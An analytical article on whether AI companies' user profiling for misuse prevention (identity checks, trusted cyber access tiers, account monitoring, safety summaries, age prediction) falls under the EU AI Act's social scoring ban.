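# When does profiling users to prevent AI misuse become prohibited social scoring?

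## What does the EU ban on social scoring prohibit?

Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them better or worse according to the rating. Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) prohibits some forms of it when an AI system does the rating. The ban applies to public bodies and private companies, including those that offer AI chatbots and screen their users for misuse.

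Such screening usually involves profiling, which in EU data protection law means the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, for example to predict their behaviour or reliability. The screening may begin with a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a banking term for verifying who a customer is and sometimes what they intend to do. It may produce a risk profile, which is a number, label, flag or written note recording how likely the company thinks a user is to misuse the service. It may also lead to risk-based access, where a user's capabilities or restrictions depend on the risk the company thinks they pose.

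Suppose someone spends three weeks asking a chatbot about network scanning, then about one make of industrial controller, then about getting past its login. No single conversation breaks the AI company's rules, but an automated monitor analyses the conversations together and labels the account a possible cyber risk. The chatbot then stops helping that user with security code, though everything else still works. The user might be planning an attack, or might be an engineer at a water company testing the company's own equipment. The AI company would call the restriction a safety measure. The engineer could answer that the AI company had used an automated system to judge a customer on weeks of behaviour and impose a penalty, which sounds a lot like social scoring.

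### The conditions of the ban

The wording in force appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Article 5(1)(c) concerns AI systems "for the evaluation or classification of natural persons or groups of persons", where the result is a "social score" with certain bad consequences. As a test, it has five parts:

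1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people "over a certain period of time".
3. The basis is their social behaviour, or their personal or personality characteristics, whether the system knows, infers or predicts these.
4. A social score results.
5. The score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment which either (a) takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or (b) is "unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity".

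A practice is prohibited only if it meets all five conditions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, groups the same material into three conditions in its official interpretation of the prohibitions, the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). A practice must likewise meet all three to be prohibited.

Within the fifth part, however, meeting either (a) or (b) is enough. A company that looks only at data from its own chat service can still break the law if it bans someone for life over a trivial breach. It can also break the law with a mild restriction if it relied on records bought from a dating site. "Detrimental" treatment must cause harm, but "unfavourable" treatment need not. The European Commission takes "unfavourable" to mean only that a person fares worse than others because of the score. It also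 reads "leading to" as covering scores that are capable of leading to such treatment, so a regulator can act before anyone has been treated that way.

The ban applies to both providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. One company can be both, and building a system for in-house use counts as putting it into service. In the example above, the relevant system is the monitor, not the chatbot. If the AI company built the monitor and runs it on its own customers, it is both provider and deployer. If it licensed the monitor from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and the AI company is the deployer, and each is responsible for its own part.

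The ban can apply to companies based outside the EU. The Act covers providers anywhere that place systems on the EU market, which the European Commission says includes offering access through a web interface or an application programming interface (API). It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when their system's output is used in the EU. So the ban would probably apply to a California company that labels the accounts of users in Lyon.

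The first part of the test excludes some simple controls. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A trained classifier that checks conversations for signs of misuse fits that definition, but a hand-written rule that locks an account after three failed card payments probably does not.

The engineer's case easily meets the first three parts of the ban, because the monitor is an AI system, it drew on three weeks of conversations, and it judged the user by conduct. The label probably counts as a score, since the European Commission accepts that a score can take the form of a label. The engineer was also treated worse than other customers, so the legality of the restriction depends on whether the company used data from an unrelated context, and whether losing help with security code was justified and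 proportionate to what the engineer did.

### Purpose, and the saving for lawful evaluation

EU laws open with numbered recitals, in which the legislators give their reasons. According to *Recital 31*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, they banned social scoring because it may produce discriminatory outcomes, exclude whole groups, and violate the right to dignity and the values of equality and justice. The legislators had in mind systems that combine "multiple data points" about people's behaviour "in multiple contexts".

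An AI company could use that last phrase to argue that its monitor may not be the kind of system the legislators meant, because it covers only one service. The argument has some force, but I doubt it would win a case alone, because Article 5(1)(c) does not require multiple contexts. Courts use recitals to interpret an article, but cannot use them to add a condition that the article lacks. The recital also lists scoring by personal characteristics as an alternative, and does not mention multiple contexts there.

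The recital's closing sentence is more useful to a company. Under it, the ban leaves alone "lawful" evaluations of people that serve a specific purpose and comply with EU and national law. Keeping a chatbot from helping with break-ins is a specific purpose, unlike rating customers as good or bad people. But the word "lawful" makes the exception nearly circular, because the ban itself can make an evaluation unlawful. In practice, the sentence gives a court reason not to treat evaluating people for a defined and legitimate purpose as suspect in itself. The company must still show that it chose suitable data and a fitting response.

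### The Chinese system behind the ban

The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, was much narrower. It would have stopped public authorities, and those acting for them, from rating people's "trustworthiness". Newspapers connected the proposal with China's social credit system. So did some of the bodies that took part in the legislation, including the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions and cited Chinese practice when it asked for a stronger ban. In the popular picture of that system, the state gives every citizen a single score based on everything they do and uses it to decide what they may have.

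Scholars of Chinese law who have studied the social credit system report that China has no national score for citizens. The system consists mostly of government records on whether companies obey regulations. Agencies share these records with one another, and banks can use them in lending. Some local governments have run voluntary points schemes for residents, with rewards such as cheaper bus fares or a waived library deposit. The most disputed measure against individuals is a court blacklist of people who evade judgments in bad faith. The blacklist bars them from flying, taking high-speed trains, staying in expensive hotels or sending their children to costly private schools.

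The blacklist resembles a flagged chatbot account more closely than the imagined citizen score does. People are blacklisted for a particular breach, and the list keeps no running total of their worth. But being blacklisted affects travel and schooling, whereas the engineer in the example loses one function of the service where the suspicious conduct took place. A chatbot company would be much closer to the Chinese model if its flags affected people's dealings with their bank or employer.

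Legislators dropped the terms "public authorities" and "trustworthiness" from the draft ban before they adopted the Act in 2024. Removing the first extended the ban to private companies. Removing the second meant the ban was no longer tied to judgements of moral character and left "social behaviour", which can describe almost anything people do in dealings with others. The final ban is broader than the draft, and its limits are less clear. Nearly any scoring of people draws on social behaviour in this sense, so the limits have to come mostly from the conditions on treatment.

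One example of prohibited scoring in the European Commission's guidelines resembles the popular picture of China's social credit system. In it, a municipality blacklists residents for too little volunteering, late library books and rubbish left out on the wrong day. Other examples resemble events in Europe. In one, a tax authority profiles parents for childcare benefit fraud and drives families into debt, which the Commission compares with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In another, a labour agency scores unemployed people partly on marital status and chronic illness. The Commission notes that Poland abandoned a similar system after it was found unconstitutional.

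### What the Commission guidelines say about platforms

Two passages in the guidelines bear directly on screening AI users. In the first, the European Commission lists practices that the ban does not prohibit as such, provided they comply with the AI Act and other law. The list includes credit scoring, fraud detection and "scoring of users' behaviour on online platforms". The second gives "Online platforms profiling users for safety reasons on their services" as an example of scoring outside the ban, provided that the data is relevant to the context and purpose of the assessment and the evaluation does not lead to detrimental treatment "disproportionate to the gravity of the user's misbehaviour".

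This is the best authority an AI company has for the view that safety profiling can be lawful, and it fits the engineer's case fairly well. The monitor used conversations from the service it was protecting, and the company withdrew one capability but left the account open. However, the two conditions are nearly the reverse of the fifth part of the ban. The example therefore confirms that safety is a legitimate purpose, but a company must still prove much the same things as before.

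It also assumes that the user misbehaved, but the engineer did not misbehave. The Commission does not indicate what treatment is proportionate when a harmless user is wrongly flagged as dangerous (a false positive). One could judge proportionality by what the company reasonably believed when it acted, or by what the user actually did. Under the second approach, almost any penalty for an innocent user is disproportionate.

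A smaller difficulty is that the example refers to a "platform". In EU platform law, an online platform stores its users' material and spreads it to the public, which a private chat with an AI model does not do. The reasoning behind the example does not seem to depend on publication, so it should extend to chatbots, but the European Commission has not said so. The rules are clearer for lenders, because the Commission can refer them to the Consumer Credit Directive, which specifies the kinds of information a lender may consider and rules out information from social networks. The Commission names no comparable list for safety profiling on platforms.

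The European Commission's guidelines do not bind courts. They state that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act, and that their examples are merely indicative because each case needs its own assessment. A company could follow the platform example closely and still lose in court. The guidelines still matter because regulators work from them. *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains Article 5 to the public and takes its detailed overview of the prohibitions from the Commission's text.

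### Dates, adoption and amendments

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The rules on supervision and enforcement have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The Forum had found no announced enforcement action over social scoring by March 2026, so there is very little practice against which to test the Commission's reading.

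The Commission approved a draft of the guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban began to apply. It could not formally adopt them until they had been translated into all the official languages, as the German news site heise online explained in *AI Act in practice*. The Italian legal site BioDiritto dates the adoption to July 2025 in *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), and the Bundesnetzagentur dates the full set of language versions to 29 July.

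The EU has since amended Article 5, but Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the social scoring ban in point (c) keeps its 2024 wording. The amending law is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It adds two prohibitions, one on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

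The new prohibitions began to apply on 2 December 2026. In a press release that day, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the European Commission opened a consultation, running until 8 January 2027, on draft guidelines for them. The drafts complement the existing guidelines, so the passages on platforms still stand.

The amendment is relevant to user screening because a provider can now break Article 5 if its system foreseeably produces the forbidden images and it lacks reasonable safeguards. The legislators' reasons for the European Union's amending regulation list "usage restrictions" and "abuse detection mechanisms" among the measures such a provider could take. They add that a provider with effective control over its system, for instance through a web interface, might follow and report cases of misuse, in full compliance with privacy and data protection law. It would be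 odd for the legislators to recommend abuse detection under one part of Article 5 if they thought another part outlawed it. Still, they created no exemption from the social scoring ban, so a company that detects abuse has to comply with both parts.

### Bans outside the EU

Few other places have a rule that would help the engineer. In 2021 the member states of UNESCO, a United Nations agency, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence that advises against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The recommendation does not bind states or private companies. Germany and Italy had proposed the clause with China in mind. China still accepted it, probably because the Chinese government does not regard its own system as what the clause describes.

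The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, contains a binding ban on social scoring that borrows much of the EU wording. Like the EU ban, it covers scores that lead to detrimental treatment that is either in an unrelated context or disproportionate. It also covers scores that lead to the infringement of a person's legal rights. But the ban applies only to governmental entities, so a private AI company that restricted an Austin engineer's account would not violate it.

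## How do AI companies profile users to prevent misuse?

As of late 2026, AI companies screen users in several ways, and the water engineer whose chatbot stopped helping with security code could use some of them to get that help back. In most of them, the company first collects signals, such as a passport scan, the text of a chat or the time of a login. Software or staff assess the signals, and the company then records a result against the account and changes what the account can do. A user who objects can sometimes appeal.

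Some safeguards act on a single question rather than on a user's account. The AI company Anthropic, for example, switches users of its model Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model when a filter flags a biology question, and the company need not know anything about the person who asked. An August 2026 update cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), and users should notice the difference mostly on everyday health questions. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, hitting such a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". The social scoring ban becomes a more serious concern when a company keeps a filter's result and lets it affect how it treats the same person later.

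### Where customer checks for AI came from

Banks verify their customers because money-laundering laws require it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out the computing power used to train and run AI models. The US government would require these companies to keep records on their customers and report high-risk ones. A threshold, adjusted over time, would exempt customers who were not developing the most advanced models, so the scheme was aimed at organisations that might build a dangerous one. AI companies now check people who want to use a finished model, and they mostly decide for themselves which customers are risky.

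### Identity checks

Anthropic asks some Claude users for a government-issued photo ID, and may also ask for a live selfie. Someone verifying on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes the triggers loosely. Anthropic may ask for verification when a user tries to access "certain capabilities", during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures.

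A separate company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Its system turns the selfie into a facial geometry template, a set of measurements of the face, and matches it against the document. Anthropic can view the records on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but does not copy or store the images. Anthropic says Persona must delete the data within limits Anthropic sets. CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* pointed out that Anthropic's privacy policy does not specify those limits for documents, selfies or face templates.

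Anthropic gave a narrower explanation of the checks in June 2026, while it was revising its privacy policy. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes a change, effective 8 July, that covers verification data and applies only to consumer accounts (the Free, Pro and Max plans). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* and SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), Anthropic said the requirement would affect a "small subset of users" whose accounts it had flagged for possible violations but had not banned, and that the check gave them a way to appeal.

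The help page and the June explanation describe different situations. A user who shows a passport to open a new feature has not been accused of anything. Anthropic already suspects a flagged user, who must hand over more personal data to contest that suspicion. It is unclear how a passport would resolve the suspicion, since it confirms the user's name but doesn't show what they intend to do. A verified name might help Anthropic recognise someone it had banned before, or discourage a user who was relying on anonymity, but the company has not explained how it weighs a successful check against the original flag.

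Near the top of the help page, Anthropic promises to use verification data only to confirm who a user is. Further down, it adds "to meet our legal and safety obligations", which could cover much more.

A user who fails the check can try again several times and then contact Anthropic through a help form. The company says most failures result from problems like a poor photo or the wrong document. Even after a user passes, Anthropic may ban the account for other reasons, including repeated violations. A banned user can appeal through a form that goes to the company's Safeguards team.

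### Trusted access to cybersecurity tools

Trusted access programmes give vetted users capabilities that a company withholds from ordinary accounts. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began piloting one for security work in February 2026, alongside a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to repair a program or someone who wants to attack it. Intent inference, which is estimating what a user intends from requests, conversations or account history, often fails when the words are the same in both cases. OpenAI therefore also considered who was asking. It kept automated monitors running for suspicious activity, and warned that they might affect legitimate security professionals while it adjusted them.

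The levels have changed several times since. By June 2026 OpenAI offered its standard GPT-5.5 model to everyone, the same model with looser safeguards to approved defenders, and a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised attack testing. In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives approved users general models with fewer blocks on defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking a patch. Red adds specialised cybersecurity models.

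For some tasks, Blue access allows little more than no approval, while Red access allows far more. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out requests involving advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them without approval and 2.0% with Blue access. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

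Individuals can now apply to OpenAI only for Blue. OpenAI reserves Red for approved businesses and other organisations, though a few individuals hold it as exceptions. The water company could apply for Red so that its engineer could test the login on its own controllers, but a freelance consultant with the same skills and written permission could not. The consultant's best option might be to work through an approved security firm, since OpenAI also lets selected partners use its restricted models on customers' behalf. The partner keeps the access, under safeguards that can include identity checks, logging and human oversight, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

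The gap between Blue and Red widened in the autumn. Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only Red loosens them on the newer GPT-6.2 models. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval, even for users with Red.

Individual applicants go through a government ID check and know-your-customer checks with Persona, and OpenAI considers other "trust signals" such as the health of the device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI may also ask applicants about their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do. Its listed criteria include risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion favours people whom OpenAI thinks useful and has little to do with whether they are dangerous, so a rejection does not necessarily mean that OpenAI suspects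 the applicant of anything.

Individual members must also protect their accounts with a hardware security key, a small device that stores a login credential and is hard to copy. The rule guards against thieves taking over a trusted account. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September 2026 and now gives existing members until 1 October. Members who do not comply return to standard access but keep their ordinary ChatGPT accounts and chats. A member can therefore lose security capabilities without any change in their behaviour.

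Rejected applicants have few ways to contest a decision. Some can reapply, but OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, the company removed access from the affected Blue accounts and apologised for the error. Those users had to reapply under the current criteria, with no guarantee of regaining access.

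Even after approval, OpenAI may block a request that looks dangerous or too ambiguous, or route it to another model.

Anthropic runs a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. It used to have one level of access and now has three for newer models, starting with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* explains that applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and attest to certain security controls, and that individuals can get only the Defense Access tier. Anthropic also has a Life Sciences Verification Program for biology. Microsoft has a broader category, Limited Access Services, for which customers must register and be approved under Microsoft's eligibility and use criteria.

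A security researcher might therefore get different answers from different companies. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of service that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in November 2025. It found that the restrictions varied substantially in strictness and specificity, and identified particular complications for security researchers.

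### Monitoring accounts

Users usually apply for trusted access, but companies also monitor those who don't. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) is about violence, but the process it describes could also be used against other kinds of misuse.

Automated systems first check users' writing and behaviour for warning signs. These systems include classifiers, which sort material into categories such as harmful and harmless, and reasoning models, which can analyse a conversation at greater length. OpenAI also uses blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises known files by their digital fingerprints.

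When a system flags a conversation or an account, trained staff review the flagged exchange, the conversation around it, and "any relevant patterns of behavior over time". OpenAI reasonably explains that software may pick up a signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. But this wider review also means the company judges more of the user's history. That history might make a novelist's violent scene look less alarming if it follows forty earlier chapters, or make a vague remark look worse if it follows six months of angry messages.

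OpenAI's reviewers decide whether a user broke its policies and whether the user may carry out an act of violence. OpenAI treats this judgment of past conduct and this prediction about a person together. Reviewers can dismiss a case, give it low priority or send it for closer examination. In the most serious cases, investigators assess the overall risk against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible danger to others.

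If OpenAI decides that someone has committed a bannable offence, it aims to cut off access immediately. It may disable the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Because such a ban applies to the person, not just one account, OpenAI has to keep enough information to recognise them. Its April description does not explain how it links accounts or how long it keeps this information. Users can appeal, and OpenAI says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome". In its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI promises to work to correct its mistakes.

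Anthropic describes a wider range of responses. If it suspects that a user has violated its policy, it may warn them, slow or limit their access, suspend them or terminate their account. The engineer's loss of one function would fall near the mild end of that range. As the policy is worded, suspicion is enough for any of these steps. OpenAI's policy likewise reserves the right to withhold access when the company "reasonably" believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Neither company commits to first establishing that the user did something wrong.

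### Notes that carry over between conversations

Suppose a ChatGPT user writes one evening about wanting to hurt a former colleague, and a week later asks in a new chat how to find out when an office car park empties. The second question looks ordinary if the model has no access to the first conversation. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) explains the "safety summaries" that OpenAI introduced for cases like this.

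A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, which OpenAI describes as "short, factual notes about earlier safety-relevant context". If a note is relevant to something the user says later, ChatGPT can take it into account, and might try to calm the situation, refuse to give harmful details or steer the user towards something safer. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT gave the intended safe responses more often after updates that included these notes.

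OpenAI limits the notes to rare, high-risk situations, currently suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and says they are not a general memory or a way to personalise the service. It keeps them for a limited time but has not published how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when the system should create a note, how much earlier context might matter and how long the model should consider that context.

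OpenAI says a note leads to more careful replies. It does not mention locking accounts because of notes, or letting users read or correct their notes. A user who had been quoting song lyrics might therefore get guarded answers for a while and not know why.

OpenAI says that it may explore similar methods for biology or cybersecurity, "with careful safeguards in place". The notes would then be much closer to the engineer's case. A note that someone had sounded suicidal could lead to gentler answers, which would probably do the user little harm if the note was wrong, but a note that someone had spent three weeks asking about industrial controllers could lead to refusals in the middle of a legitimate job. Security professionals ask suspicious-looking questions every day, so they would presumably have such notes written about them far more often than other people.

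### Predicting a user's age

OpenAI also estimates whether each account on ChatGPT's consumer plans belongs to someone under 18. It does this to protect teenagers, not to catch misuse, but the method is similar. The system uses the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they are active, their patterns of use and the age of the account. It also uses the person's stated age, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, but can override it.

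If the system predicts that a user may be under 18, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens. The user keeps the account but gets less graphic violence, less sexual or violent roleplay and fewer features. The prediction can change, so OpenAI may suddenly move an adult who has used the ordinary version for months to the teen version.

An adult who is being treated as a minor can change this by proving their age to Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI makes more definite promises about data in *Age prediction in ChatGPT* than Anthropic has made for its identity checks. Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the images. Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops running predictions on the account. People can email OpenAI to object to its use of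 their data to predict age.

Of these practices, age prediction gives users the clearest way to correct a mistake, partly because a document can prove a user's age but not their lack of harmful intent. However, an adult mistaken for a minor must show a stranger their face or passport to regain the access they had before.

Google was already using a comparable approach on YouTube when OpenAI launched age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) compared the two.

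### What the companies forbid their own customers to do

The companies that run these systems also ban their customers from social scoring. OpenAI's current policy, in effect since 20 November 2026, bans using its services to evaluate or classify people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data. It lists social scoring and profiling as examples.

This policy is far broader than Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act because it has no condition about unrelated contexts or disproportionate treatment. Read literally, it would stop a small company from using an OpenAI model to spot abusive customers. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* paraphrases the Act for customers and includes both conditions, so the company knows the narrower rule. Perhaps it drafted the policy broadly to be safe and does not intend to enforce it against ordinary fraud or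 safety checks.

Anthropic forbids customers to use its models to rate people on "their trustworthiness or social behavior without notification or their consent". An Anthropic policy from some years ago prohibited social scoring as a business use without that qualification. Article 5(1)(c) of the EU AI Act has no exception for people who were notified or agreed, so a customer could obtain everyone's consent, satisfy Anthropic's current clause and still break EU law, although Anthropic separately prohibits illegal uses. The current policy also allows content moderation, as well as fraud detection that people have agreed to.

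The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct bans "social scoring or predictive profiling" that would lead to discriminatory, unfair, detrimental or unfavourable treatment, among other harms. This is closer to the Act because it depends on how people are treated afterwards. The code also requires customers to take measures to detect "fraudulent user behavior" when people create accounts and while they use them, so Microsoft evidently does not regard all monitoring of users as social scoring.

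These rules bind customers, not the companies that wrote them, so OpenAI does not breach its own usage policy when it reviews a user's behaviour over time. But if OpenAI argued that classifying people by their conduct is harmless when the purpose is safety, an opponent could point out that its policy has no such exception.

### The practices compared

| Practice | Data | Output | Consequence for the user | How to contest it |
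|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request filter (Anthropic, biology) | The user's question | Flagged or not flagged | A less capable model answers | Apply for adjusted safeguards |
| Identity check (Anthropic) | Photo ID, selfie and face template; registration details for organisations | Verified or not verified | Access to some capabilities, or a way to appeal against a flag | Further attempts, then a help form |
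| Trusted access (OpenAI) | Identity checks, device signals, planned work, account security | Approval for a tier, or rejection | Fewer refusals on security work, or standard access | A new application in some cases; support staff cannot override the decision |
| Account monitoring (OpenAI) | Conversations and behaviour over time | A flag, then a reviewer's judgement about rule-breaking or danger | No action, closer investigation or a ban that extends to other accounts | Appeal to OpenAI |
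| Safety summaries (OpenAI) | Earlier conversations about suicide, self-harm or harm to others | A short written note, kept for a limited time | More cautious replies in later conversations | No procedure announced |
| Age prediction (OpenAI) | Topics, times and patterns of use, account age, stated age | A prediction that the user is under or over 18 | Teenage protections and fewer features | Selfie or ID check through Persona |

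## Is a user's risk profile a social score?

Most of the risk profiles that AI companies keep on individual users are probably social scores in the AI Act's sense, but most are probably still lawful. In most cases, this depends on the ban's last condition, which concerns the treatment that follows from a score. The earlier conditions still matter because a practice must meet every condition to be banned, however harsh its effects.

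### What form a score can take

The European Commission accepts that a score may take various forms, including a number (for instance between 0 and 1), a ranking or a label. If the monitor in the water engineer's case rated the account 0.83, placed it ninth in a queue for review and tagged it "possible cyber risk", each of those results would count as a score on its own.

The ban covers both evaluating people, which involves judging them, and classifying them. The European Commission explains that classifying is wider, because a system can sort people by age, sex or height without judging them. OpenAI's age prediction, for example, sorts users by a predicted characteristic, using the topics they discuss and their habits over time, without assessing whether they are honest or dangerous. An adult whom it mistakes for a teenager loses features. This seems to meet every condition of the ban except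 perhaps the last, though few people would call it social scoring in ordinary speech.

Written notes are harder to classify. "Asked on 3 May how to get past a controller's login" records an event, while "May be planning a break-in" assesses a person and is therefore a label. OpenAI describes its safety summaries as factual, but its model writes them only in high-risk situations, so having one puts a user in a category even if it is entirely accurate.

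A company could reply that "score" means something narrower than "record", because numbers, rankings and labels make it easier to compare users than a paragraph of prose does. A court might accept this argument for a record that only lists events. The argument is weaker for a note that characterises the user, because a chatbot can read "seems dangerous" and become more cautious, just as it would with a risk rating of 0.9. If prose never counted as a score, a company could avoid the ban by having its software write sentences instead of numbers.

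Suppose the chatbot keeps no notes, but rereads a user's old conversations before each answer and responds more cautiously because of what they contain. Its assessment of the user exists only while it composes the reply. Article 5(1)(c) requires a social score "leading to" bad treatment, which suggests that the score and the treatment are separate, and here they are hard to tell apart. The company could fairly argue that it produced no score. But the user would be treated no better than someone with a written label, and would have less chance of finding out why. The European Commission does not discuss such a case.

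### Behaviour and characteristics

"Social behaviour" has no agreed meaning, according to the legal scholar Nathan Genicot, who asks in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* whether a person's browsing history counts as social behaviour in the way that social media posts do. The European Commission reads the term broadly to include conduct in business settings, such as paying debts and "behaviour when using certain services", and using a chatbot fits that description. The Commission adds that the term "usually" covers data from multiple sources, but "usually" allows for exceptions, so a company that monitors only its own service can't rely much on this point to argue that the term doesn't apply.

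The ban also covers scores based on personal or personality characteristics, so it could apply even if typing to a chatbot were not social behaviour. The European Commission's list of these characteristics includes profession, interests, reliability and location. They can be known, inferred or predicted. A job title the engineer entered when signing up is a known characteristic. If the monitor concluded from the questions that the user handles industrial controllers, that characteristic is inferred. An estimate that the user will attack a water plant is a prediction.

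Amnesty International Nederland (2025) pointed out, in a submission to the Dutch data protection authority written with two other rights groups, that the threshold is the same whether a company used known, inferred or predicted characteristics. The difference may matter later, because the European Commission says it can affect how accurate and fair a score is, especially if the system is opaque or relies on data that is hard to verify. A prediction of malicious intent is very hard to verify, unlike a job title, which can be checked with an employer.

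The Commission treats "personality characteristics" as in principle a synonym for "personal characteristics". Genicot sees no reason for this, and traces "personality characteristics" to psychology and its tests of aptitude and temperament. The disagreement matters little here because the ban lists both terms.

Amnesty International Nederland would classify risk profiling as social scoring, whether by a public body or a private company, because an estimate of how likely someone is to break a rule is an estimate of how reliable they are. But it defines risk profiling as selecting people on statistical grounds, without a concrete suspicion about the individual. The engineer's label might fall outside that definition, because the monitor reacted to the engineer's own questions. A company could not rely on that definition, however, since the ban expressly covers scoring by behaviour and has no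 exception for well-founded suspicion.

### How long is "a certain period of time"?

The European Commission takes this phrase to mean that the data must span a period. A one-time rating of data from "a very specific individual context" may therefore fall outside the ban. The Commission gives the example of a refugee camp where cameras and motion sensors monitor residents. If the authorities use data collected over a period of time to assess whether particular migrants might abscond, the assessment meets the condition.

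So whether a system meets the condition depends on how much history it uses, not how often it runs. A monitor that runs once on six months of conversations meets the condition. A filter that looks at one message at a time and keeps nothing does not, even if it runs a thousand times a day.

The European Commission sets no minimum length for the period, which leaves some cases unclear. AI agents now work on a single programming task for hours, so one session can contain more of a user's conduct than a month of short chats. A company might also divide a user's history into sessions, score each one separately and let each result influence the next. Regulators would probably treat the linked sessions as one period, because the Commission wants them to consider all the circumstances so that nobody can circumvent the ban.

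### People, organisations and ratings by other users

The ban protects natural persons, alone or in groups. In principle, an AI company may therefore score a business customer by its ownership, country of registration or security certificates without falling under Article 5(1)(c). The European Commission makes an exception for an organisation's score that combines assessments of the people in it and directly affects them. For example, if a monitor rated the conversations of forty employees at the water company, and the AI company suspended all forty because the combined rating was high, those employees might have a claim. An indirect effect on individuals, such as the effect on residents when their town receives a smaller budget, is not enough.

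A freelance developer who trades through a one-person company and verifies as an organisation is a harder case. If the AI company refuses access because the business register lists the firm as dissolved, it has assessed a legal entity, but if a monitor later flags the account because of what the developer typed, it has assessed a person, who then loses the service. The European Commission excludes the scoring of organisations from the prohibition only where the evaluation does not rest on the behaviour or characteristics of individuals, so the company name on the account should make no difference. The Commission's examples concern groups, such as all the employees of a firm or the students of a school, but it would be strange to protect two business partners and not a sole owner.

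Ratings that users give one another are mostly outside the ban. A driver's stars on a ride-sharing app combine passengers' opinions, which the European Commission notes need not involve AI. Genicot makes the same distinction, because AI scoring estimates how someone will probably behave, whereas stars only summarize what customers thought. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer rates the software, so it doesn't raise the question. Where a service lets people report other users, a simple count of complaints would be like the driver's stars, but this reason for exempting it would no longer apply if an AI system combined the complaints with other information to classify the person.

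### Does human review break the link?

The ban applies only if the score causes the bad treatment, though it need not be the only cause. In the European Commission's example, a public authority combines an AI system's assessment with a human assessment of further facts. The ban can still apply if the AI-generated score plays "a sufficiently important role in the final decision". Adding a human reviewer therefore does not by itself take a scheme outside the ban.

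Whether a user's risk profile is a social score depends on what the reviewers do. If OpenAI's staff often disagree with the monitoring software's flags, a ban results mainly from their own judgement, but if they approve nearly every flag, the ban in effect results from the software. A company could check this by counting how often its reviewers overrule the software, though a low figure could also mean that the software is accurate.

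Human reviewers may defer too much to risk profiles. Respondents to the Dutch authority's consultation on social scoring cited research showing that people tend to rely too heavily on social scores, even when the system is transparent, according to the trade news site PPC Land. In an earlier Dutch consultation on human intervention in automated decisions, respondents described reviewers who followed the algorithm for some groups of people and used their own judgement for others. Whether reviewers at AI companies behave the same way is an open question.

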